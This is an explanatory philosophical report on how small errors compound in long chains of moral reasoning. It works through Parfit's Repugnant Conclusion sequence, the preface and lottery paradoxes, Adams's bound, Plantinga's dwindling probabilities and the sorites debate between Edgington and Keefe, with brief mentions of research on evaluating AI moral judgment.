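# How small errors add up in long chains of moral inference

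## What a chain of moral inference is, and the example used throughout

A chain of moral inference is a series of moral judgments in which each one starts from the result of the one before. It usually begins with a case on which nearly everyone agrees and ends with one on which people disagree, or which nobody has thought about yet. Courts reason in roughly this way when they extend a precedent to a dispute that differs from it in one respect, then treat the new ruling as a precedent. Moral philosophers do it too, often reaching cases much less like the one they started with. A person or machine can judge almost every step correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion, and it is not obvious how many steps that takes.

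Suppose you have promised to look after a neighbour's dog while she is at sea and can't be reached. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep the promise. Looking after a dog includes taking it to a vet when it is hurt. The dog has begun to limp badly, so it needs a vet today. The vet recommends an operation for £900, and the neighbour, who adores the dog, would say yes if you could ask her. You may do in her name what she would agree to. If you spend money in her name, she should pay it back. So the neighbour owes you £900 for an operation she has never heard of. Each step looks sound, yet someone who hears only the conclusion may well hesitate to accept it.

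### Terms

The promise is a *settled case*, meaning a moral case that nearly everyone agrees on and that a chain starts from. A *step* is one inference from an accepted case or claim to the next, and a *chain* is a series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The dog story has five steps. The *per-step reliability*, written p, is the probability that a judge gets a single step right, so the error rate is 1 − p.

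The *end reliability* is the probability that the chain's conclusion is right. It can be higher than the probability that every step is right, because a wrong step does not guarantee a wrong conclusion. For example, you might misjudge what the neighbour would say to a £900 operation, but if she told you before she left that she would cover any vet's bill, she still owes you the money.

The *tolerated length* is the largest number of steps a chain can have while staying above a chosen level of reliability. Someone who only wants a conclusion that is more likely right than wrong can accept a longer chain than someone who wants to be 95% sure.

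Finally, the *endpoint verdict* is the judgment one makes about the last case without using the chain. In the dog story, it is the thought that people do not owe money for things they never agreed to. Often the chain and the endpoint verdict agree, and nobody notices that there were two ways of reaching the conclusion. The hard cases are those where they conflict.

### Why the far end is hard to check

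Small steps are persuasive because if two cases differ only slightly, whatever holds of one probably holds of the other. Franklin (2013), in *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation*, finds the same pattern well outside ethics. One of his examples, from the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, is our trust in microscopes. We trust a magnifying glass because we can compare what it shows with what the naked eye sees. We can then check a stronger glass against the first one, and so on up to the most powerful microscope. Another example is flood prediction. With fifty years of records, an estimate of the worst flood in a thousand years is much less secure than an estimate of the worst in a hundred. Franklin concludes that greater closeness generally makes an argument stronger, but that it is unclear how much stronger, or why.

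A moral judge's position is like that of the flood forecaster. Near the start of a chain there is something to test the judge against. One can collect settled cases, change each of them a little, and count how often the judge gives the answer that nearly everyone gives. At the far end this test is unavailable, because there is no agreed answer to count against. (The forecaster can at least wait for the flood.)

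Researchers who evaluate the moral judgments of AI systems have run into this problem. *Position* (2026) distinguishes what a model cares about from whether it can work out what those commitments entail in practice. It argues that evaluators have neglected the second, which is the skill a chain of moral inference requires. Having a second model do the grading doesn't help much. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this, when nobody has the right answers, to letting students mark each other's homework. UAB, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reports on a paper in *Nature*, written with researchers from Google DeepMind, that calls for proof of moral competence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as how to allocate organ transplants.

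Testing the judge on cases with known answers is a guide to its reliability on other cases only if its skill carries over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies a problem with relying on similar transfer in AI agents that do research people struggle to check. To know that success on easy tasks predicts success on hard ones, someone must already be able to evaluate the hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured transfer where the answers to both easy and hard questions were known. It trained language models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on questions of another, using data sets that include school science and arithmetic problems, and found only limited transfer in either direction. This does not show that moral judgment fails to transfer, since a moral case late in a chain need not be hard in the way an arithmetic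 problem is, but it does mean that anyone relying on transfer has to argue for it.

### Spectrum arguments and mixed chains

The chain in the dog story combines different kinds of premises: a claim about what a promise covers, a medical fact, a guess about what an absent person would want, a principle about acting on someone's behalf, and another about debts. This report calls such a chain a mixed chain. A person could doubt any one of these premises without doubting the rest.

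Other chains repeat the same kind of step. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, calls these *spectrum arguments*. Each option, which may be a life, a pleasure, a harm or a whole population, is slightly worse than the one before in one respect but much better in another, and seems better overall. The argument ends in a surprising comparison between the first option and the last. In other versions, each option seems worse than the one before. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, describe a version in which each pain is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts much longer. The sequence ends in a very mild pain of enormous duration, which many people would not call worse than the agony at the start.

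Spectrum arguments resemble an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain that still counts as a heap. A *sorites argument* (from the Greek word for a heap) applies a vague word across many tiny changes until it reaches a false conclusion. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose work prompted much of this literature, denied that his own argument was a sorites argument. Pummer reports Parfit's reason, which was that each step in a sorites argument supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum argument supposedly makes things better. Philosophers still disagree about how much this distinction matters.

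Some chains fall between the two types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument of Parfit's that alternates between two premises. It starts with a population, A, in which everyone has a very good life. Adding an equal number of people whose lives are somewhat less good but still well worth living produces A+. The first premise is that adding worthwhile lives cannot make things worse, so A+ is no worse than A. A third population, B, is the same size as A+, but everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ and below the level in A. B seems better than A+ because it has a higher average and more equality. If all these populations are comparable, B is then better than A. Repeating the two steps leads to a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

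### Ninety steps from A to Z

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit named that end point the Repugnant Conclusion. It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, there is some much larger possible population that would be better, other things being equal, even though the lives in it are barely worth living. A life is barely worth living if the good in it just outweighs the bad.

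Parfit found this conclusion "very hard to accept", and according to Venkatesh's *Repugnance and Perfection*, most people share his reaction. But some philosophers accept the conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of eight groups of responses in the literature. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 scholars, holds that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding it. In this last case, then, the verdict on the endpoint is strong and widespread, but there is no agreement on whether it is correct.

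A spectrum argument also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and this report uses its numbers as the example throughout. In *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Hedden describes a sequence of populations that starts with A, ten billion people with excellent lives. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before, each with 95% as much welfare. Intuitively, the second population is better than A, since having ten times as many excellent lives more than makes up for a 5% loss in quality. The third seems better than the second for the same reason, and so on down to the last population, Z. If "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is, then Z is better than A.

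Hedden's two ratios don't specify the starting level of welfare. This report sets it at 100 in A and counts a life at about 1 as barely worth living. After n steps there are 10^(10+n) people, each with a welfare of 100 × 0.95^n. Welfare is below 1 when n > ln 100 / −ln 0.95 ≈ 89.8, so it first drops below 1 at step 90.

| Steps taken | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
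| 0 | 10^10 | 100 | 10^12 |
| 1 | 10^11 | 95 | 9.5 × 10^12 |
| 25 | 10^35 | 27.7 | 2.8 × 10^36 |
| 45 | 10^55 | 9.9 | 9.9 × 10^55 |
| 89 | 10^99 | 1.04 | 1.04 × 10^99 |
| 90 | 10^100 | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10^99 |

The table includes a row for 25 steps because the letters A to Z, read literally, allow only that many. After 25 steps, everyone would still be at about 28, some way above a life barely worth living. In what follows, A and Z are only labels for the first population and the one after 90 steps, with 89 others between them.

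In the table, total welfare grows by a factor of 9.5 at every step while welfare per person falls, so people who care about the total will think the sequence gets better, while those who care about the average will think it gets worse. Each step is small as a proportion of welfare, but the absolute loss varies, from 5 points per person at the first step to about a twentieth of a point at the last. The population soon becomes too large to picture. After 70 steps, it roughly equals common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

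At each step, a judge compares the new population with the one before it and says which is better. We stipulate that the judge is right 99% of the time at every step, which assumes that each comparison has a right answer. If the judge finds an improvement at all ninety steps, what does that tell us about how Z compares with A?

The 99% figure is not enough to settle this. It means that, over many chains of this length, the judge makes an average of 0.9 errors per chain. It doesn't determine whether those errors are scattered among the chains or bunched together in a few, whether a single error is enough to spoil the conclusion, or how much weight the endpoint verdict should have against the chain. Philosophers and AI researchers have given five answers or supplied the material for them.

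- Small doubts add up, so even a 1% chance of error at each step leaves a conclusion ninety steps away with little support from the chain.
- The steps stand or fall together, because the same ground supports all of them, and so the length of the chain matters much less than whether that ground is sound.
- The fault lies in what "better" means along the way: some populations in the sequence are only what Hájek and Rabinowicz call *almost better* than their predecessors, ranked higher on most but not all of the permissible rankings, and that relation does not carry over from pair to pair.
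- A good chain should overturn the verdict on its last case, since many well-supported judgments about small differences can outweigh one direct reaction to an outcome nobody can picture.
- A judge can catch errors on the way, by checking intermediate results against something other than the chain before building on them.

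## The view that small doubts add up, so long chains are unreliable

On this view, any step in a long chain could be wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with every step. Past a certain length, the judge therefore has little reason to trust the result, even if no single step looks suspicious. The idea isn't specific to morality, and most of the people who developed it were thinking about other subjects, such as mistakes in books or the historical evidence for Christianity.

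### Books and lottery tickets

Academic writers often say in the preface that any errors in the book are their own. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that some go further and admit that the book does contain errors. Often they mean it, and Makinson argued that this commits them to contradictory beliefs.

The author has thought about each statement in the book, s1 to sn, and believes it. But readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes what she says in the preface, that at least one of s1 to sn is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if s1 to sn are all true, the preface is false. She can see this, yet she seems to have done nothing unreasonable. She has good grounds for each statement and for the preface, and it would be rash to claim that the book had no errors.

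Makinson tentatively suggested distinguishing between calling each of the author's beliefs rational and calling the whole set rational. On this view, the example shows only that each belief is rational, which is surprising but not a paradox. He admitted that the author would still have to change her beliefs to make her position as a whole rational. Nearly fifty years later, he was more relaxed about this. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the puzzle, and partly rehabilitates the rule that lets us join two conclusions into one, but as a "lossy" rule.

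The American philosopher Henry Kyburg had already published a similar puzzle in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. But anyone who accepts all 1,000 claims must also accept that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The lottery is the simpler case because we know the odds, whereas the author and the moral judge have to estimate their error rates from past experience.

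A common reply to both puzzles is that belief comes in degrees. The author is nearly certain of each statement, but across a whole book her slight doubts add up. If she is 99% sure of each of 500 statements, and her errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are true is less than 1%. She can be confident of each statement and also confident, without contradiction, that the book contains an error. In *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, Keefe (2021) compares the puzzle with the sorites argument, as others had before her, and points out that this reply also gives the author usable advice. Telling her that one of her statements is false would be little help, since she has no idea which, but she can hold all of them a little less firmly. Similarly, someone at the end of a ninety-step chain can have good reason to doubt the conclusion without being able to name the step that went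 wrong.

### Adams's bound

In the 1960s, the philosopher Ernest Adams found the general limit on how doubtful a conclusion can be, given the doubt in its premises. The improbability of a claim is 1 minus its probability. According to *Adams's bound*, the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof. Writing u for improbability, A1 to An for the premises and C for the conclusion:

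u(C) ≤ u(A1 and … and An) ≤ u(A1) + … + u(An)

The first inequality holds because the argument is valid. Whenever all the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. For the second, Edgington imagines two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches stand for two premises with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The improbability of the pair is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' separate improbabilities, 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning extends to further premises, added one at a time.

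This is reassuring for short arguments. If two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. If each of the five steps in the dog story is 99% probable, and we treat the promise as certain, the conclusion that the neighbour owes you £900 is at least 95% probable. But with ninety steps at 99%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 10%, and with a hundred it falls to zero.

Keefe mentions a valid argument with ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, whose conclusion has a probability of 0. A lottery with ten tickets and one winner gives an example. The premises are that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 10. Each has a probability of 0.9, but together they entail that all ten tickets will lose, which can't happen. Exactly one premise is false whichever ticket wins, so the possible errors never overlap, and their probabilities of 0.1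 add up to 1.

Adams and Levine state in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the improbability of its conclusion can be as high as the sum of the premises' improbabilities, up to a maximum of 1. If each premise has an error rate of e, then 1/e or more premises no longer guarantee the conclusion any probability above 0.

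This applies only to valid arguments, a condition that is easy to overlook, as an example from Edgington shows. Suppose you think it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Then you must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose all three play each other at tennis, and you are 90% sure Mary will beat John and 80% sure John will beat Sue. You can still have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. In the sequence from A to Z, a judge can infer how A compares with Z from ninety comparisons between neighbours only if "better than" works like "gets a higher mark than". If it works like "beats at tennis", the comparison between A and Z would remain open even if all ninety were certain.

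### The product rule and the tolerated length

Adams's bound describes the worst case. The more usual estimate multiplies together the probability of each step being right, given that all the earlier steps are right. If each of these probabilities equals p, the probability that all n steps are right is p^n.

The running example says only that the judge is right 99% of the time at every step. To get from there to 0.99^n we also need the errors to be independent, which means that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. With that assumption, the tolerated length follows at once. To keep the probability that every step is right above some level s, we need p^n > s, and taking logarithms gives

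n < ln(s) / ln(p)

The inequality reverses because ln(p) is negative. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 10.5, so the chain can have at most ten steps.

| Per-step reliability | Steps with all of them right, above 90% | Steps with all of them right, above 50% | Chance that 90 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 13 | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 68 | 40% |
| 99.5% | 21 | 138 | 64% |
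| 99.9% | 105 | 692 | 91% |

So a judge who is right 99% of the time has a 40% chance of getting from A to Z without a mistake. To raise that to 90%, she would need to be right about 99.88% of the time, making one error in roughly 850 steps instead of one in a hundred. When the error rate is low, halving it about doubles how long a chain can be for the same risk of a mistake. That makes it hard to judge by feel how long a chain one can trust, since most people would struggle to say whether they are right 99% or 99.9% of the time about some kind of moral comparison, and a judge who is right 99.9% of the time can go ten times as far as one who is right 99% of the time.

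These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. With no assumption about how the errors are related, we can guarantee only a 10% chance that the same ninety steps are all correct. If the errors bunch together in a few chains, the chance of a faultless chain is higher than 40%, and could be as high as 99%. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, meaning that we need evidence for it and can't derive it from logic. The table also assumes that the judge is as reliable at step 80 as at step 1, which researchers can measure in a machine.

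### When a wrong step still leads to a right conclusion

The product rule gives the probability that every step is right, which can be far below the end reliability.

Adams and Levine illustrate this with a telephone survey of the party affiliations of 1,000 people, 629 of whom report that they are Democrats. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 of them are Democrats, but unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are, because people misreport and interviewers mishear. The first conclusion doesn't depend on any particular answer, and it holds even if 29 of the 629 reports are false. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 1,000 are right is then less than one in 20,000 if errors are independent, and Adams's bound guarantees nothing. Yet "at least 600" is at least 79% probable however the errors are related, because on average only about 6.3 of the 629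 reports are wrong, so the chance of 30 or more errors is at most 21%. If the errors are independent, "at least 600" is practically certain.

A chain has no slack of this kind, since each step depends on the one before. Its conclusion can still be right by luck or for a reason outside the chain. The end reliability is therefore the probability that every step is right, plus the probability that some step is wrong times r, the probability that a faulty chain still reaches the right conclusion. For ninety steps at 99% each, this is 0.40 + 0.60 × r, which gives 40% if r is zero and 70% if r is 0.5.

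We can work out r exactly for one simple kind of chain. Suppose a judge goes through a series of cases, deciding whether the act in each is permissible. She decides whether each new case calls for the same answer as the last one or the opposite, and carries the result forward. One wrong decision turns a right answer into a wrong one, but a second wrong decision makes it right again.

Let e be the error rate and R(n) the probability that the answer is right after n steps. The answer after the next step is right if the judge had the right answer and makes no mistake, or had the wrong answer and makes one:

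R(n+1) = R(n)(1 − e) + (1 − R(n))e

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives R(n+1) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(R(n) − ½). Each step therefore shrinks the judge's advantage over a coin toss by the same factor. Starting from certainty, R(0) = 1, the result is

R(n) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With e = 0.01 and n = 90, the probability that the final answer is right is 58%. About 37% of such chains contain exactly one mistake, and all of those end with the wrong answer. Another 23% contain two or more, and most of these end with the right one. As the chain gets longer, the probability of a right answer approaches 50%, whereas the probability that every step is right approaches zero. After 200 steps, the probability of a right answer is about 51%. A judge who only wants to be more likely right than wrong can now accept a chain of any length, but an answer that is right 51% of the time isn't worth 200 steps of work.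 For a judge who wants 90%, the longest acceptable chain grows only from 10 steps to 11.

This model suits chains of yes-or-no verdicts better than it suits the sequence from A to Z. A mistake about one pair of neighbouring populations doesn't reverse the judge's later comparisons. The mistaken step may be a slight loss that the other 89 gains easily outweigh, in which case Z is still better than A, or it may be a loss so large that nothing later makes up for it. We can't learn which by counting errors, but we can learn how often the judge will have made at least one, and so how often she will have relied on a false comparison to reach Z.

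By the same equation, doubt about the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer. Suppose we are only 90% sure of the settled case, so that R(0) is 0.9 instead of 1. This lowers the end reliability by almost 10 percentage points after one step, but by only 1.6 after ninety. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, argue that, in general, distant reasons matter less than nearby ones when reasons make their conclusions probable but not certain.

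More generally, let a be the probability that a claim is true if the previous one is true, and b the probability that it is true if the previous one is false. If each claim depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, the influence of the starting point after n steps is (a − b)^n. In the yes-or-no chain, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so the influence fades slowly. Suppose instead that each claim has substantial independent support, so that b is 0.5. The probability that the final claim is true then settles at about 98%, however long the chain is. But the influence of the starting point is practically gone after ten steps, and the conclusion is probable because of whatever makes the later claims plausible on their own.

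Atkinson and Peijnenburg welcome this result. Philosophers have worried since antiquity that if every reason needs a further reason behind it, nothing can ever be justified. If distant reasons hardly matter, that worry loses much of its force. The result is less welcome for a moral chain, which is meant to carry some of the agreement on a settled case to a case where people disagree. If the settled case is many steps away, it lends the disputed one little support.

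### Hume on long sums

David Hume gave an early version of the accumulation argument in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He grants that the rules of mathematics are certain, but says that people make mistakes when they apply them. A mathematician who has just found a proof therefore treats it as only probable. He grows more confident each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve. Merchants know that a long account is more likely to contain a mistake than a short one, so they don't rely on the bookkeeper's skill alone and also lay out their accounts in a way that guards against mistakes.

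Hume then applies this to single steps. We can break any long addition into additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too. But nobody thinks that the total of a long account is more than probable, so the single additions can't all be certain. In *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, Nelson (2024) reports that commentators disagree about how widely the argument applies. It is persuasive about things we know by proof, and less clearly so about things we see to be true at once. Many moral steps are, or seem to be, of the second kind. For example, most people would simply see that you may take an injured dog to the vet. Still, if the total is in doubt, the doubt must come from at least one of the steps, and Hume's argument is a good reason not to give any step in a long chain a probability of exactly 1.

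Hume's second argument is bolder and much weaker. After estimating how reliable I am, I should allow for an error in that estimate, then for an error in that allowance, and so on without end. Each doubt lowers my confidence, and Hume concludes that strict reasoning would leave nothing of the original belief. (He didn't think this happens to anyone, because the mind finds such reflections strained and nature makes us go on judging just as it makes us breathe.) But endless reductions don't have to reach zero if they shrink fast enough. If the first removes 1% of my confidence, the next 0.01% of what remains, the next 0.0001% and so on, almost 99% is left. I may also have underestimated my reliability, so doubt about the estimate isn't automatically a reason for less confidence. In a chain with a constant error rate, however, the reductions don't shrink, because each step removes the same proportion.

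### Dwindling probabilities

In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the American philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga used the accumulation of doubt to object to historical arguments for the central doctrines of Christianity, including one by the British philosopher Richard Swinburne. As Swinburne explains in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, such an argument must show that God exists; that God would make some kind of revelation to humankind; that one could sensibly extend the teachings of Jesus to the doctrines in question; that Jesus rose from the dead; that God thereby endorsed his teachings; and that Jesus founded a church which God preserves from error. Plantinga gave each claim a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, assuming the earlier ones were true, and he thought this generous. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of 0.35 that all six claims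 are true.

Swinburne first replies that 0.35 is the probability that all six claims are true, whereas the doctrines might be true even if some of the six are false. Plantinga had acknowledged this, but Swinburne thinks he made too little of it. Swinburne also objects that the argument would apply equally to history and science, where long arguments do reach very probable conclusions. He imagines drawing 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finding that they are all red. It seems about 90% likely that the whole batch is red. That figure is the product of the probability that the 91st widget is red, the probability that the 92nd is red if the 91st is, and so on up to the 100th. These ten probabilities must average almost 99%. The example is consistent with the product rule, since ten steps at 99% come to 90% in the table above, but it shows that intermediate probabilities can be much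 higher than the ones Plantinga chose.

McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, raises a different objection. She argues that Plantinga wrongly took the probability that God exists, given only general background knowledge, as a ceiling on the probability that Jesus rose from the dead. The resurrection has evidence of its own, such as the testimony of people who said they had seen him. If that evidence makes the resurrection more probable, it also makes the existence of God more probable, and the ceiling rises. In her example, someone who has never heard of Croatia gets an email from a stranger there. The existence of Croatians was improbable for the recipient beforehand, but the recipient doesn't have to establish it before considering whether this particular man exists, because the email is evidence for both.

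*Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (Plantinga 2006) responded to an article by Timothy McGrew, and *On the historical argument* (McGrew and McGrew 2006) replied in the same issue of the journal. Thomas Crisp revived a modified form of Plantinga's argument in 2009. He suggested that even if the historical evidence is twice as likely with a god as without one, someone who starts out 50% confident that there is a god should end up only about 67% confident. Lydia McGrew thinks that a ratio of two to one is far too low, because the evidence would be extremely improbable if there were no god. With a ratio of a hundred to one, the same person would reach 99%. By this stage the disagreement was about the strength of the evidence and no longer about the number of steps.

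Some moral chains can benefit from direct evidence in the same way. In the dog story, one step is a guess about what the neighbour would agree to. If you then find a note in which she asks you to pay for any treatment the dog needs, you no longer have to rely on the guess, or on most of the steps before it. Spectrum arguments have much less direct evidence available. No witness can report whether the 57th population is better than the 56th. The most obvious candidate for direct evidence on whether Z is better than A is the endpoint verdict, and most people judge that it isn't. So if that verdict deserves any weight, McGrew's point, which helps the historical argument, counts against the claim that Z is better.

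### Whether justified belief survives a long deduction

Some philosophers resist the idea that valid reasoning loses any justification along the way. If you are justified in believing each premise and you reason correctly, it seems natural that you are justified in believing the conclusion. It would be odd to accept two claims but refuse to accept both together. Edgington notes that this principle is compelling for absolutists, her term for people who explain belief without degrees of certainty. But if it holds for two claims, we can apply it again to their conjunction and a third claim, and keep going until an author believes that her entire book is true.

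An absolutist can avoid the problem by requiring complete certainty for belief, because whatever follows from certainties is also certain. Edgington objects that we would then believe almost nothing. A judge who is 99% sure of each of the ninety comparisons between A and Z would believe none of them, and so could not begin the chain.

The author could instead keep her belief in the whole book and drop the preface. Makinson found this unsatisfactory because the author would have to ignore what she learned from her earlier books. Suppose our judge likewise goes through a hundred chains of ninety steps, with independent errors, and declares at the end of each that she has made no mistake. She will be wrong about sixty times.

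A more promising defence replaces belief with knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so if the judge knows each of the ninety comparisons, all of them are true. If "better than" is also transitive, Z is better than A. On this view, an author whose book contains an error didn't know the statement that turned out to be wrong. The defence is consistent, and it allows knowledge to be preserved through a deduction of any length. But the judge can't use it to decide what to trust, because about sixty of her hundred chains contain at least one comparison she didn't know, and it may have felt just like the others.

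Edgington points out that the principle is nearly true when we apply it once. Joining one claim at 99% to another at 99% lowers our confidence by at most one further percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice, and the loss becomes serious only after many repetitions. The author of a book can at least admit this in a preface. A judge working through a chain has no such occasion, because she adds one step at a time, treats each result as the next starting point, and forgets the doubt that came with it. This does the dog-sitter little harm, since five steps at 99% still leave about 95%. But if a court extends a precedent ninety times, and each new judge takes the last ruling as given, each will see only the 1% risk in their own step.

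## The view that the steps stand or fall together

The product rule treats the errors at different steps in a chain as independent. That suits an author who has different evidence for different parts of her book. It suits a spectrum argument less well, because a judge who makes ninety comparisons of the same kind probably makes them all for the same reason. Her comparisons are then all right or all wrong, depending on whether that reason is good, so stopping after ten would not make an error less likely.

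The argument for this view comes from a debate about vague words. Dorothy Edgington, whose matchbox proof of Adams's bound appeared above, thinks doubts about vagueness add up the same way doubts about facts do. Rosanna Keefe thinks they don't. Neither was writing about moral chains, but they disagree about whether the number of steps matters.

### How truth leaks away in a sorites

Imagine a line of 4,000 men. The first is seven feet tall, and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the man before him. The first man is tall. A hundredth of an inch seems too little to make a difference, so if the first man is tall, the second is too, and if the second is, so is the third. By the end of the line, we have to say that a man less than four feet in height is tall.

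As in the preface paradox, each premise is convincing but the conclusion isn't, and the natural complaint is that there are too many premises. In *Vagueness by Degrees* (1996), Edgington argued that the two paradoxes also have similar explanations. She gave each statement a *verity*, its closeness to clear truth. "The first man is tall" has a verity of 1, "the last man is tall" has a verity of 0, and statements about the men in the middle fall somewhere between. We could know a man's exact height and still hesitate to call him tall, so verity doesn't measure ignorance. Edgington nevertheless held that verities combine as probabilities do.

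Keefe illustrates this with two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek. Tim is slightly taller. If we count Tek as tall, we have to count Tim as tall too, so the verity of "Tim is tall" given that decision is 1. If we count Tim as tall, the verity of "Tek is tall" given that decision is slightly less than 1. The verity of "both are tall" is the verity of one statement multiplied by the verity of the other given the first.

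Adams's bound carries over under these rules, with shortfalls from clear truth in place of improbabilities. Suppose the verity of "this man is tall" drops evenly from 1 to 0 over a hundred steps, and each premise denies that one man is tall and the next isn't. The verity of "this man is tall and the next one isn't" is the verity of "this man is tall" minus that of "the next man is tall", which is 0.01, so each premise has a verity of 0.99. The hundred premises fall short by a total of 1, which is just enough to allow a conclusion with a verity of 0.

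This explains how each step can be so convincing when the whole argument is hopeless. On Edgington's view, as Walters describes it in *Introduction to Conditionals, Paradox, and Probability*, the premise is extremely plausible at every point in the series because its verity is just short of 1. But Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities, and they try to answer both questions using the way our concepts relate to each other.

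### One reason for every step

Keefe objects that the sorites doesn't need thousands of premises. It needs only two:

- The first man is tall.
- If one man is tall and another is a hundredth of an inch shorter, the second man is tall too.

The second premise is about as convincing as any of the separate steps, and it leads to the same absurd result. Keefe argues that it is also closer to what we believe. Nobody has formed separate opinions about the 237th and 238th men in the line. If someone asks about that pair, we say that a hundredth of an inch is too little to matter, which is a reason to accept every step at once.

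The preface has no such short form. The author's reason for believing a date on page 12 is no reason to believe a quotation on page 300. The only single premise that would cover the whole book is "everything in this book is true", which is exactly what she doesn't believe. (Real books are often less tidy. A historian who has taken forty statements from one diary will be wrong about many of them together if the diary is a forgery.)

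Edgington's rules give the general premise about the men a verity of 0. Wherever we draw the line in the hundred-step example, exactly one man is the last tall one, so the claim that no such man exists is clearly false. Keefe thinks this damages the explanation of why the sorites tempts us. According to that explanation, we find each premise convincing because it is nearly true, but the general premise is just as convincing and isn't nearly true.

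On other theories, a general claim is as true as its least true instance, so this one would be nearly true. But then two nearly true premises lead to a false conclusion, and even a short argument is unsafe. An author who worries about small doubts adding up can still trust her arguments when they have two or three premises, but someone relying on a false general principle can't trust even those.

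Alan Hájek, who developed the idea of "almost better" with Rabinowicz, has defended Edgington's comparison. He relies on an experiment, described by Walters, in which people name the colours in a series of patches running from clearly blue to clearly green. People abandon the starting colour early in both directions, so they call some patches green when coming from the blue end and blue when coming from the green end. Hájek thinks that switching early is rational and is best explained by a version of the preface paradox, presumably because the doubt about keeping the same word builds up from patch to patch.

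The result counts against the claim that people apply only one rule at every step. If they reasoned only that neighbouring patches look alike and so deserve the same name, they would keep the starting colour too long, but they give it up too soon. However, they can also see that the patches are getting greener. Nobody can inspect the seventieth population between A and Z in that way, so someone judging it has much less to rely on besides the rule.

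### Moral steps that share a principle

Many moral chains can be shortened as easily as the line of men. Suppose everyone agrees that the dog-sitter may spend £900 of the neighbour's money on the operation. If £900 is acceptable, it would be odd to object to £910, or to £920 after that. After nine hundred such steps, the dog-sitter may spend £9,900. All nine hundred steps follow from one premise, that if you may spend a certain sum on the dog, you may spend £10 more.

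The original dog story is a mixed chain. Its five steps have five separate grounds, so the product rule is a reasonable first estimate.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that a spectrum argument is best understood in its short form. His main example is a series of pleasures, each slightly less intense than the last but much longer. The argument's only premise about the steps is what he calls a *generating principle*: for any pleasure at one level of intensity, there is a better one at the next level down. If "better than" is also transitive, some barely noticeable pleasure is better than an ecstatic one.

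The sequence from A to Z also has a generating principle: for any population whose members are all equally well off, a population ten times as large is better if each member has 95% as much welfare. A judge who accepts this doesn't need to think about the 57th comparison, because her confidence in it, like her confidence in the 58th, comes from the principle. Other judges who accept the principle will share her mistake if it is false, so their agreement adds little support.

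### What 99% means when errors are shared

Suppose first that such a principle is either right at every step or wrong at every step, with a 99% chance of being right. Each step is then 99% reliable, as the running example requires. The chance that all ninety steps are right is also 99%, and it would be the same for nine thousand steps. This is far above the 10% minimum that Adams's bound guarantees, because the errors always occur together.

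A more realistic judge is better at some kinds of chain than at others. She might be excellent at weighing pains against each other and mediocre at comparing populations. Let q be the probability that she gets a step right in a given kind of chain, and suppose her errors are independent given q. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how q varies across kinds. Under Beta(99, 1), q has density 99q^98 between 0 and 1, and its average is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. The judge is then right more than 99% of the time for about 63% of kinds, and less than 97% of the time for about one kind in twenty.

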